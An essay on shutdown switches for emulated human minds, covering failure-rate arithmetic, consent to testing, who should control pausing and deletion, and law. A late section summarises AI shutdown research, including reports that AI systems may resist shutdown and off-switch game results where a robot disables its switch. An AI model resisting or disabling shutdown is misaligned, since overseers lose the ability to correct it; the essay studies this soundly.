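Take a switch that develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, or one every 50 years. With a yearly test, its probability of failure is

0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01

and with a monthly test it is

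0.02 × (1/12) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0008

More frequent testing alone has made the same switch 12 times as reliable. To reach one in 10,000, operators would have to test it about every 3.7 days. This assumes that each test finds every fault and that engineers repair the switch immediately.

The other usual method is to add switches. Suppose each switch fails on one demand in 100 and wrongly calls for a pause at one check in 100. The second rate is far too high for a real device, but it keeps the sums simple. If the switches fail independently, the results are as follows.

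| Arrangement | Fails when needed | Stops someone needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1% | 1% |
| Two switches, either can stop the model | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two switches, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three switches, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Letting either of two switches act gives the best protection against being stranded, and it fits the earlier conclusion that it is usually better to pause needlessly than to fail to pause. Requiring two of three switches to agree gives up some of that protection but avoids nearly all spurious stops, which would matter to people whose lives kept being interrupted. It also lets engineers test one switch at a time, because a single vote doesn't stop anybody.

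Staggering the tests of two switches also lowers the chance that both are broken at once. If engineers test both on the same day each year, both have gone a year without a check just before the next test. With the fault rate above, the average chance that both are broken is then (λ*T*)²/3, or one in 7,500. If engineers test them six months apart, it falls to 5(λ*T*)²/24, or one in 12,000.

But redundancy helps only with independent faults. Suppose that in one emergency out of 1,000, something disables every switch at once. With *n* switches, the probability that they all fail is

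0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01<sup>*n*</sup>

which comes to 0.011 for one switch, 0.0011 for two and 0.001001 for three. The second switch makes the system ten times as reliable and the third improves it by about 9%. A hundred switches wouldn't get it to one in 10,000.

Operators can make the switches less likely to fail from the same cause by making them different. One could be a software lease, and another a simple electronic device that stops the machines running the brain model. Different programmers would write the code for each. They could still misread the specification in the same way, and if both switches call the same program to halt the model, a bug in that program would make both fail.

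### Testing the switch on somebody

*Proof testing*, guidance on an instrument engineers' forum, recommends testing a safety system from end to end under the conditions expected in a real emergency. For an emulation, that means disconnecting a person from their body and then stopping their mind. Unlike a test on a valve, this would require the person's permission.

Engineers could begin with a stand-in that isn't conscious. They might run a human-scale network with its connections shuffled, or make the host replay recorded spikes. A replay is probably safer, at least on a functionalist view, because the recorded neurons don't cause one another to fire. Engineers could crash a stand-in thousands of times, at full speed, with faults too dangerous to try on a person. These tests would show whether the monitors detect a broken link, whether all the machines halt at the same step and whether the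 checkpoint is complete. They wouldn't show how a living mind's activity changes when its body disappears, or whether a person resumes unharmed. A more lifelike stand-in would be a better test, but it would also be more likely to be conscious.

A short pause, with the person's consent, tests the whole chain. The danger is limited because the engineers cause the fault themselves and can reconnect the body at once if the switch doesn't work. With the emulation at human speed and people watching, a failed test might mean a few seconds of numbness. But these precautions also make the test less realistic. It doesn't show how the switch would behave at 1,000 times human speed, or during a fault the engineers didn't anticipate, with half the data centre failing too.

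The inconvenience depends on what each test includes. A ten-second halt every four days takes up about 15 minutes a year. If every test also saved a full checkpoint, which takes 33 minutes, the person would lose about 50 hours a year. It would make sense to test the halt often and the saving rarely, and *Proof testing* accepts different intervals for different parts. Operators could also use the emergency switch for every routine pause, such as when they replace a machine, so that each pause also tests the switch.

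Consent is harder to judge when the operator also controls the computer that keeps the person running. People would have to be able to refuse a test without being moved to a worse host. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, especially if somebody has engineered them to agree or made many copies of one unusually compliant individual. An operator who needs thousands of tests could be tempted to copy one compliant volunteer thousands of times. Each copy would remember having agreed, and each would be another person the operator was responsible for afterwards. The results would also be weak evidence of whether the switch would work for anyone with a different brain.

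Partial tests avoid most of this. Engineers can check a monitor, a timer or a channel without sending the final command to halt. They can also halt the brain model for a single step, which the person wouldn't notice. Operators of shutdown valves run a similar test, moving the valve a little way without closing it.

The danger is that people come to rely on these tests and stop doing full ones. Suppose that a monthly partial test finds 90% of hidden faults, and nobody runs a full test for ten years. The other 10% of faults build up all that time, and the average probability of failure is

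0.9 × 0.02 × (1/12) ÷ 2 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.011

That is slightly worse than one full test a year with no partial tests. Adding a yearly full test to the monthly partial ones would reduce it to about 0.0018. Partial tests are worth having, but an emulated mind still has to agree to be stopped once a year for the full test.

### Is the person who comes back unharmed?

After a simple pause, the host can answer part of this question by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the saved state with one of the state it has loaded. If they match, almost certainly nothing changed in storage.

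A matching fingerprint is less reassuring if the saved state was already wrong. The machines might have saved at slightly different moments, or the person might have spent a week without a body before the pause. Even a perfect state could run badly on a replacement host. Operators would have to examine how the mind works to find such problems.

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose tests for a related purpose, measuring how closely an upload matches the person whose brain was scanned. They suggest looking at three things.

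- The activity of the network, including how often neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary and how strongly cells fire together.
- Mental abilities. In an N-back test, for example, a person watches a series of letters and responds when the current one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. Other tests cover planning, language, attention and movement.
- Personal memories and skills, such as something only that person would remember, or their professional expertise.

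The network tests seem especially useful after an emulation moves to another host. Linssen and Koene note that neurons can start firing in artificial synchrony if a simulation's time steps are too long. An operator who saw such synchrony after a restart would know to suspect the new host's settings.

By their standard, an upload should match the original person rather than score highly on tests, so an upload of somebody with dyslexia should still have dyslexia. Operators should likewise investigate if a person comes back from a pause suddenly better at arithmetic.

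Comparing an emulated person before and after a pause is easier than comparing an upload with a biological brain. Linssen and Koene expect the shock of being uploaded to change people's personalities and goals, which makes any mismatch hard to interpret. Someone who is already an emulation doesn't go through that change. But operators would need recent test results from before the accident, so they would have to run the tests regularly during normal operation.

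Psychological tests would still raise false alarms and miss real damage. People often do better the second time they take a test. They may do worse if they are frightened, as Orne and Scheibe's students did. Memory tests can cover only a tiny sample. Suppose that a faulty restart has erased one memory in 1,000, and operators ask about 100 memories chosen at random. Treating memories as separate items, which is a simplification, the chance of finding any loss is

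1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.095

or less than one in ten. The person might not notice either, since people rarely know what they have forgotten.

Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging an upload. The same must be true of tests run after a pause. Running a second copy from the checkpoint and comparing the two would be more thorough, but if Bostrom and Shulman are right, it would also create a second instance of whatever the person was experiencing. It seems better to check the fingerprint, look at the network's activity, run a short set of tests and then ask the person how they are, that day and again some weeks later.

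### Could anyone show one failure in 10,000?

If a switch works in every one of *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be fairly high, and the trials could have been lucky. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, engineers need

0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

which gives *n* ≈ 30,000 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in all. Monthly tests on one person would take 2,500 years to reach 30,000. Monthly tests on 1,000 people would take two and a half years.

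Engineers could halt a stand-in once a second and finish 30,000 trials in a little over eight hours, but those trials would be far from independent. Although they would show that this switch worked during the test, it would take months of observation to learn how often such switches develop hidden faults while sitting idle for that long.

For hidden faults, years of service are a better measure than trials. To average one failure in 10,000 uses with monthly tests, a switch must develop no more than 0.0024 hidden faults a year. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 1,250 years of service without a fault, which 1,000 switches could build up in 15 months. If programmers change the software during that time, much of the evidence will apply to the old version rather than the new one.

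Shared causes of link and switch failure are a bigger problem, because tests on ordinary days don't reveal them. The direct way to measure their effect is to record how often the switch works when the link really fails. At one link failure per person per decade, observing 30,000 failures would take 300,000 person-years, or 300 years for a population of 1,000.

A claim of one in 10,000 would therefore have to rest on several kinds of evidence. Thousands of trials on stand-ins, with varied and deliberately awkward faults, could show that the design works. Proof-test records could show how often hidden faults appear. The program that halts the model could be small enough for mathematicians to prove that it meets its specification. Engineers would mostly have to argue from the design that no shared cause they know of could disable everything at once. That argument may be right, but it doesn't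 measure how often such a failure would happen, so an operator who reported it as "one in 10,000" would be overstating what anyone knew.

One in 100 is a more realistic figure to demonstrate. It takes about 300 real link failures without a failed switch, which 1,000 people would experience in three years. That sounds like a poor level of safety for somebody's mind, but faster discovery can make up for a lot of it. Suppose that a separate team, using different software, checks every hour that each person can still control their body. At 1,000 times human speed, the expected harm is

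0.1 × 0.01 × 1 hour × 1,000 = 1 subjective hour a year

for each mind, compared with 300 subjective days in the example at the start of this section. The unlucky person whose link and switch both failed could still spend 1,000 subjective hours, or about six weeks, waiting for the next check. At human speed they would wait an hour at most.

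## Who should control the switch?

Even a perfectly reliable switch can do harm if the wrong party controls it. Its holder could use it to kill an emulated person, refuse to use it while that person suffers, or disable it so nobody else can use it. The obvious candidates are the emulated person, a guardian they appoint, the operator of the host and a public authority. The evidence for choosing between them comes from a novel, medical practice, political philosophy and decision theory.

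### The Copy who couldn't leave

In *Permutation City* (Egan, 1994), a man deliberately has the failsafe removed from a simulated copy of himself. In the prologue, set in 2045, Paul Durham wakes in a simulated flat and realises that he is a Copy, the novel's word for an upload. The original Durham is alive and well outside the simulation. The Copy wants to be shut down at once. Every Copy has an emergency menu with a picture of a figure on a parachute, and choosing it is meant to shut the Copy down. He chooses it, confirms, and pulls a lever, which comes away in his hand. Inside the parachute pack is a note from the original Durham, who has paid someone to alter the software.

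Durham did this because his four earlier Copies had all shut themselves down within 15 subjective minutes. The novel's Copies run 17 times slower than a brain, so those 15 minutes lasted more than four hours outside. He had plenty of time to hear their reasons but ignored them. He also re-ran the four Copies hundreds of times with small changes to their surroundings, hoping that one would stay. Even a working exit therefore did very little for them, because Durham could always start another run.

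The law in the novel didn't protect the Copy either. It required an exit, but only through a technical software standard, because Copies had no rights. Durham had also cut the Copy's line to the outside world, so the only other person who knew about the breach couldn't report it.

But by the time the Copy has showered, eaten breakfast and walked out into the simulated sunshine, he no longer knows whether he wants to stop or to live indefinitely. If the lever had worked, he would never have reached that point. Fiction isn't evidence of how uploads would feel, and Durham's deception was wrong whatever the Copy came to want. Still, the scene is a good argument against both an exit that the operator can secretly remove and an exit that is instant and permanent.

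### What goes wrong with each holder

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability. You are vulnerable to someone if you need something to flourish, only they can provide it, and they are free to withhold it. An emulated person needs to keep running, so they are extremely vulnerable to anyone with sole control of the switch. Small children depend on adults in a similar way, but they grow out of it.

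The emulated person seems the natural person to control the switch, since it is their life. But if only they can use it, they may be unable to do so when stranded. If the switch deletes them, they can't undo a decision made during a few minutes of distress. An operator who wanted the hardware back could pressure them to use it by raising the rent or letting their simulated world decay. An intruder could send the command in their name. Passwords don't solve this, because anything the person knows is somewhere in the host's memory, where whoever controls the host might read it. Someone with that much access might even edit the person so that they sincerely asked to be deleted.

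A guardian can act when the person can't, and doesn't have to pay for the hardware. But guardians die, lose interest and sometimes stand to inherit. They can also be far too slow. If a guardian takes ten minutes to answer the phone, a person running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a wait of nearly a week.

The person whose brain was scanned would be a particularly bad guardian. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, worry about a donor who regrets being uploaded but can't turn off the emulation "due to ethical regulation". This is a bad outcome for the donor, but the regulation seems right, because once the emulation has lived for a while, turning it off would end somebody else's life.

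The operator will usually notice a fault first and can act fastest. But the operator also pays for the electricity, so it saves money by keeping a person paused. If its negligence left someone stranded, that person is also the main witness against it. The conflict of interest is worse if the emulation works for the operator. Feygin and colleagues ask whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stops working on a project because it no longer sees the value, and whether a contract signed by the original person binds the emulation. An operator with sole control of the switch could act without answering either question.

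A public authority could keep records for a century and has no rent to collect. But it would be slow, and it might know little about the people it was protecting. A government that could switch off any emulated citizen could also use that power against its critics.

### What hospitals already do

Doctors have long had to decide when to stop life support. Their rules cover patients who can speak for themselves, those who can't, and those who left instructions.

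An advance directive contains instructions that a patient writes in case they later lose the ability to decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets adults refuse treatment this way. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk. The patient can cancel it while they can still decide.

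An emulated person's directive could state how long they are willing to stay paused, who may wake them, whether engineers may restore an earlier checkpoint, and when to delete them. The mind that wakes up after a brain scan may be a different person from the one who signed a directive before it, so it is unclear whether that directive binds the emulation. Hospitals don't face this problem with their patients' directives. It seems safest to treat the old directive as temporary and ask the emulation to write a new one once it has had time to settle in.

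The American Medical Association's code of ethics lets patients who can decide for themselves have any treatment stopped, including life support, even if they will probably die. Under the code, stopping a treatment is ethically no different from never starting it. If the patient can't decide, a surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen or, if nobody knows that, what is best for them. A guardian could follow the same order for an emulated mind. The guardian would have a great advantage over a hospital surrogate, because a paused person doesn't get worse while people think.

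The closest precedent is the implanted defibrillator, a failsafe inside a person that can itself cause suffering. It detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a painful shock. In someone dying of another illness, it can keep delivering shocks that no longer do any good. In 2004, Nathan Goldstein and colleagues published a survey of relatives of 100 people who had died with an implanted defibrillator. Clinicians had discussed turning it off in only 27 cases, and eight of the 100 patients received a shock in their last minutes.

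The Heart Rhythm Society, an American professional body, published guidance in 2010 on turning off implanted heart devices. A patient who is able to decide may have the device turned off, whether or not they are terminally ill, and a surrogate may request it for a patient who can't decide. The guidance distinguishes this from assisted suicide and euthanasia. Clinicians who object may decline to turn off the device themselves, but must involve a colleague who will.

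Holding a magnet over most implanted defibrillators suspends the shocks until somebody takes the magnet away, so a nurse can do it in an emergency. Turning the device off permanently takes special equipment and a documented order. An emulation could likewise have a quick, reversible stop that many people can trigger and a slow, permanent one that requires a documented order.

Deleting an emulation is more drastic than turning off a defibrillator, since the patient may live for years without it. It is closer to turning off the pacemaker of someone whose heart won't beat unaided. The 2010 guidance allows that too, but many clinicians are more reluctant to do it.

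### Easy to pause, hard to delete

The table sets out one way to divide these powers.

| Action | Who can start it | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The person, the guardian, the operator, the authority or the automatic switch | Nobody |
| Resume within the first minute or so | The software, if the body link passes its test | Nobody |
| Resume later | The guardian, the operator or the authority | One of the other two, following the person's directive |
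| Change or remove the switch | The operator | The person and the authority |
| Delete | The person, at the time or in a directive | Two of the guardian, the operator and the authority |

Under these rules, anyone can always leave immediately, but they are put into storage. Egan's Copy would have had a working lever, and its decision would have been reversible.

A person can't calm down while in storage, so someone who asks for deletion would have to run for a while, with a working body and somebody to talk to, and then ask again. Suppose the required wait is two weeks. At 1,000 times human speed, two subjective weeks pass in 20 minutes of clock time, too short for a guardian to find out whether anybody has been pressuring the person. But two weeks of clock time would be 38 years for the person. The rule therefore has to set minimums for both subjective time and clock time, and the person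 could spend most of the clock-time wait paused or slowed down.

Requiring two parties to resume someone creates a new danger, because a key holder may disappear. Suppose that over several decades each holder has a 10% chance of dying, going bankrupt or losing the key, independently of the others. If there are two holders and both are needed, the chance that nobody can resume the person is

1 − 0.9² = 0.19

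With three holders, any two of whom are enough, it is

1 − (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1) = 0.028

A third holder cuts the risk from 19% to about 3%.

Cryptography can enforce the rule, so that it doesn't rest on a promise. The host encrypts the checkpoint and splits the key using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height *k* at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis:

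*y* = *k* + *ax*

where *a* is a random number. Each holder receives one point on the line. If *k* is 7 and *a* is 4, the points might be (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. (Real systems do this with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around.)

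If two of the three holders destroy their points, nobody can read the checkpoint again, which amounts to deletion. A single holder can't delete the person this way, but an operator with the only copy of the encrypted file could erase it, so a second organisation should also store the file.

This system works well for a stranded person, because the automatic switch pauses them without anyone's permission, but it protects people less well from needless pauses. If four people or organisations can each pause someone, and each does so needlessly once a decade, that person loses part of their life every two and a half years on average, not counting the automatic switch's own errors. The operator should have to record who paused whom and why, and to seek a decision on resuming within a day. Anyone who repeatedly misuses the power to pause should lose it.

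Dividing control among key holders also fails if two of them collude. In a country where the state controls the company that runs the host, the operator and the authority are effectively one party. Someone who feared this could appoint a foreign court or charity in place of the local authority.

The table forbids Egan's Durham from altering the exit on his own, but he controls the software and could easily have done it anyway. Someone independent has to test the exit from outside and speak to the Copy in private, since even one phone call that Durham couldn't tamper with would have exposed him.

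The remaining difficulty is what to do when a person keeps asking for deletion and is refused. The rule for objecting clinicians suggests that a key holder who can't agree in conscience must hand the decision to somebody who will consider it. Meanwhile, the person should be free to stay paused. It seems reasonable to wake them once more to ask whether they have changed their mind, but Durham's hundreds of attempts show why the directive should limit how often this can happen.

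### Copies that no switch reaches

All these powers apply only to copies that somebody knows about. Sandberg, quoted in *Sims and Vulnerability*, warns that emulations could be victims of undetected illicit copying.

A checkpoint's size offers some protection against theft at first. Sending two petabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take about 44 hours, and a competent operator ought to notice the transfer. But the same data would fit on about 70 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which a dishonest employee could take away in a van.

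A lease doesn't stop a stolen copy, because the thief's computer can ignore it. Encryption is more useful, because an encrypted checkpoint can't run without its key. If the key holders later destroy their shares of the key, every encrypted copy becomes useless at once, including copies nobody knew about. This is the nearest thing to a shutdown switch for unknown copies, but it works only if the thief never gets the key. While a person is running, their state is normally unencrypted in the host's memory. Sandberg suggests protecting it with tamper-resistant hardware or encrypted simulation.

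Once a stolen copy is running, other people have to find it. Chomanski points out that a secret emulation laboratory would need a lot of staff and resources, and that investigators could look for unusual energy use. Such a search could plausibly work for the first human emulations, but it would be much harder if emulations became cheap.

A directive can't simply order the deletion of every copy, because the person who signed it can't consent for a copy that has since lived separately.

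### Protecting people from their protectors

Chomanski imagines that a genie offers a man called Balthasar a frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop. The child will probably have a decent life, but will have an indestructible device in their body that can change their personality or kill them instantly. Only Balthasar will control it. Accepting the embryo seems fine if everybody in Balthasar's world always acts justly, and is plainly wrong if everybody is cruel. In a world like ours, whether it is right to accept depends on what would stop Balthasar from misusing the device.

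This is why Chomanski puts institutional design ahead of individual ethics. But imperfect people would also staff the institutions. Companies or interest groups could capture a licensing board. Several studies have found that child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little evidence that the ethics boards that review medical research protect its subjects. Democratic control might help, but voters may not care enough to check how the government treats emulations.

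He therefore prefers competition. Emulations would earn money and pay protection agencies, which would have to treat them well or lose them as customers. They might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. This fits Vrousalis's definition, since a person who can get protection from many suppliers is less vulnerable to any one of them.

The proposal works poorly for the people who most need protection. A paused person can't earn money, compare agencies or move to another country, and a stranded person can't even complain. Their position is closer to that of emulated cats and dogs, which Chomanski discusses separately because animals can't sign contracts. He suggests letting other people sue on an animal's behalf and keep part of the damages, which would give strangers a reason to look for abuse. That seems better suited to paused people than competition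 does. He admits that it could also give strangers a reason to hope for abuse, and suggests that insurers might limit this.

Competition could still be useful before a shutdown, while the person is awake and has money. They could choose an agency as their guardian and pay it in advance to hold a key, test the switch and sue if the operator failed to wake them.

### A mind that wants to go on

An emulated person who enjoys life has a reason to distrust any shutdown switch, even one meant to protect them, because they would lose the rest of their life if nobody ended the pause. They might try to disable the switch.

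AI researchers study a similar problem in machines that may have no feelings. A machine has a reason to avoid being switched off whenever that would stop it from reaching its goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) notes that some experiments already support the idea that AI systems may resist shutdown.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

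Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the human allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

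0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 10 = 7 − 10*e*

which is more than 4 only if *e* is below 0.3. In this example, the robot should wait as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that was 99% sure of its plan would wait only for a human who erred less than once in 100 decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt at all would wait only for a perfectly rational human. They also give an example where waiting would be a mistake: a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch.

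Later work found that the result is fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when humans reason imperfectly, a robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that a robot may have reason to disable the switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation.

The game doesn't describe an emulated person and an operator, because the person has goals of their own and the operator may reach for the switch only to save money on electricity. It fits better if a guardian who wants what is best for the person controls the switch. By the same reasoning, the person should let the guardian overrule them on questions where the guardian is less likely to be wrong. These will often include questions about faults in the body link, which a guardian's engineers can inspect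 from outside, but seldom whether the person's life is worth living. The game therefore gives some support for letting others pause a person but leaving the decision to delete to that person.

### Why not remove the wish to live?

A more radical approach is to build a mind that doesn't care whether it is stopped, but this is difficult. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this means giving up something they value. Such agents can be exactly indifferent to shutdown, but only on what Thornley later called a knife edge. A slight improvement to the longer future would make the agent want to survive, and a slight improvement to the shorter one would make it want to stop.

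Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. If two futures both end on Friday, such an agent picks the one in which it achieves more. If one ends on Friday and the other on Monday, it chooses at random, and making either one better doesn't change that. It therefore won't give up anything to change the time of its shutdown. Thornley reports that a training method for this worked in simple agents.

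In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. Its makers would offer shutdown in return for useful work. They could also lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, so an AI that learned to hack would use that skill to switch itself off.

Conitzer develops the idea by putting the AI inside two enclosures, a weak one within a strong one, with the button between them. An AI that becomes dangerously capable should break out of the weak enclosure first and press the button. But Conitzer warns that the designers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability. He also warns that people might restart the AI with the button harder to reach, which is much like what Durham did to his Copies.

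These may be reasonable ways to design an AI that has no interests. An emulation, though, starts with a particular person's wishes, and for most people the wish to live is among the strongest. Removing it would make the emulation a less accurate copy and undermine any consent it gave. If an operator removes someone's wish to live and then asks permission to delete them, any agreement is a result of the edit and can't count as valid consent.

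The change would also affect the rest of their life. Thornley compares his agents to someone who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. A person like that would see no point in taking medicine or looking before crossing the road, except to avoid pain. In the single-author preprint *Existential Indifference*, Mao (2026) proposes modelling AI on a mind that has stopped valuing its own continuation, but says this state isn't desirable in humans.

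A wish for shutdown is even more dangerous if the mind has copies. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI might regard all its copies as itself and try to destroy every one. An emulated person could easily have copies, and some philosophical views about identity would support the belief that they are all the same person.

It is better to give people less reason to resist. Suppose that someone expects 40 more good years and thinks there is a 1% chance that nobody will resume them after a pause. The pause then costs them an average of

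0.01 × 40 years = 0.4 years

or nearly five months, so their reluctance is perfectly rational. For that risk to cost less than an hour of life, the chance of being forgotten would have to be below about 1 in 350,000. A reliable way to resume people would therefore do more to make them accept the switch than any change to their minds.

### What the law says

There is probably no law written for emulated persons, since no such persons exist. A court would have to apply rules made for other things, and under most of them an emulation would count as software and data. Whoever owns or rents the host would therefore control the switch by default.

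Some existing laws could make matters worse. Under European data protection law, people can in many circumstances require a company to erase their personal data. A living donor might argue that an emulation of their brain is personal data and demand its deletion. Under a provision of the EU's 2024 AI Act that has yet to take effect, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar. If the Act covered an emulation, it would guarantee that somebody could stop the emulated person without guaranteeing that anybody would restart them. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence as a legal person, and a court might have to decide whether an uploaded human counts as artificial intelligence.

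Research rules offer more protection, though mostly to the donor. Feygin and colleagues argue that the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for research on humans, would cover uploading and arguably later research on the emulation, since the emulation would count as identifiable human data. The declaration isn't a law. Animal emulations might have even less protection. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act already excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, so an emulated mouse would be unlikely to get more protection than a living one.

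Legislators may take decades to agree on whether an emulation is a person. A technical standard could come sooner because it wouldn't have to settle that question. It could require every host to have a working pause, a protected checkpoint and an outside inspector. The Copies in Egan's novel had a similar standard, but Durham's Copy had no inspector.
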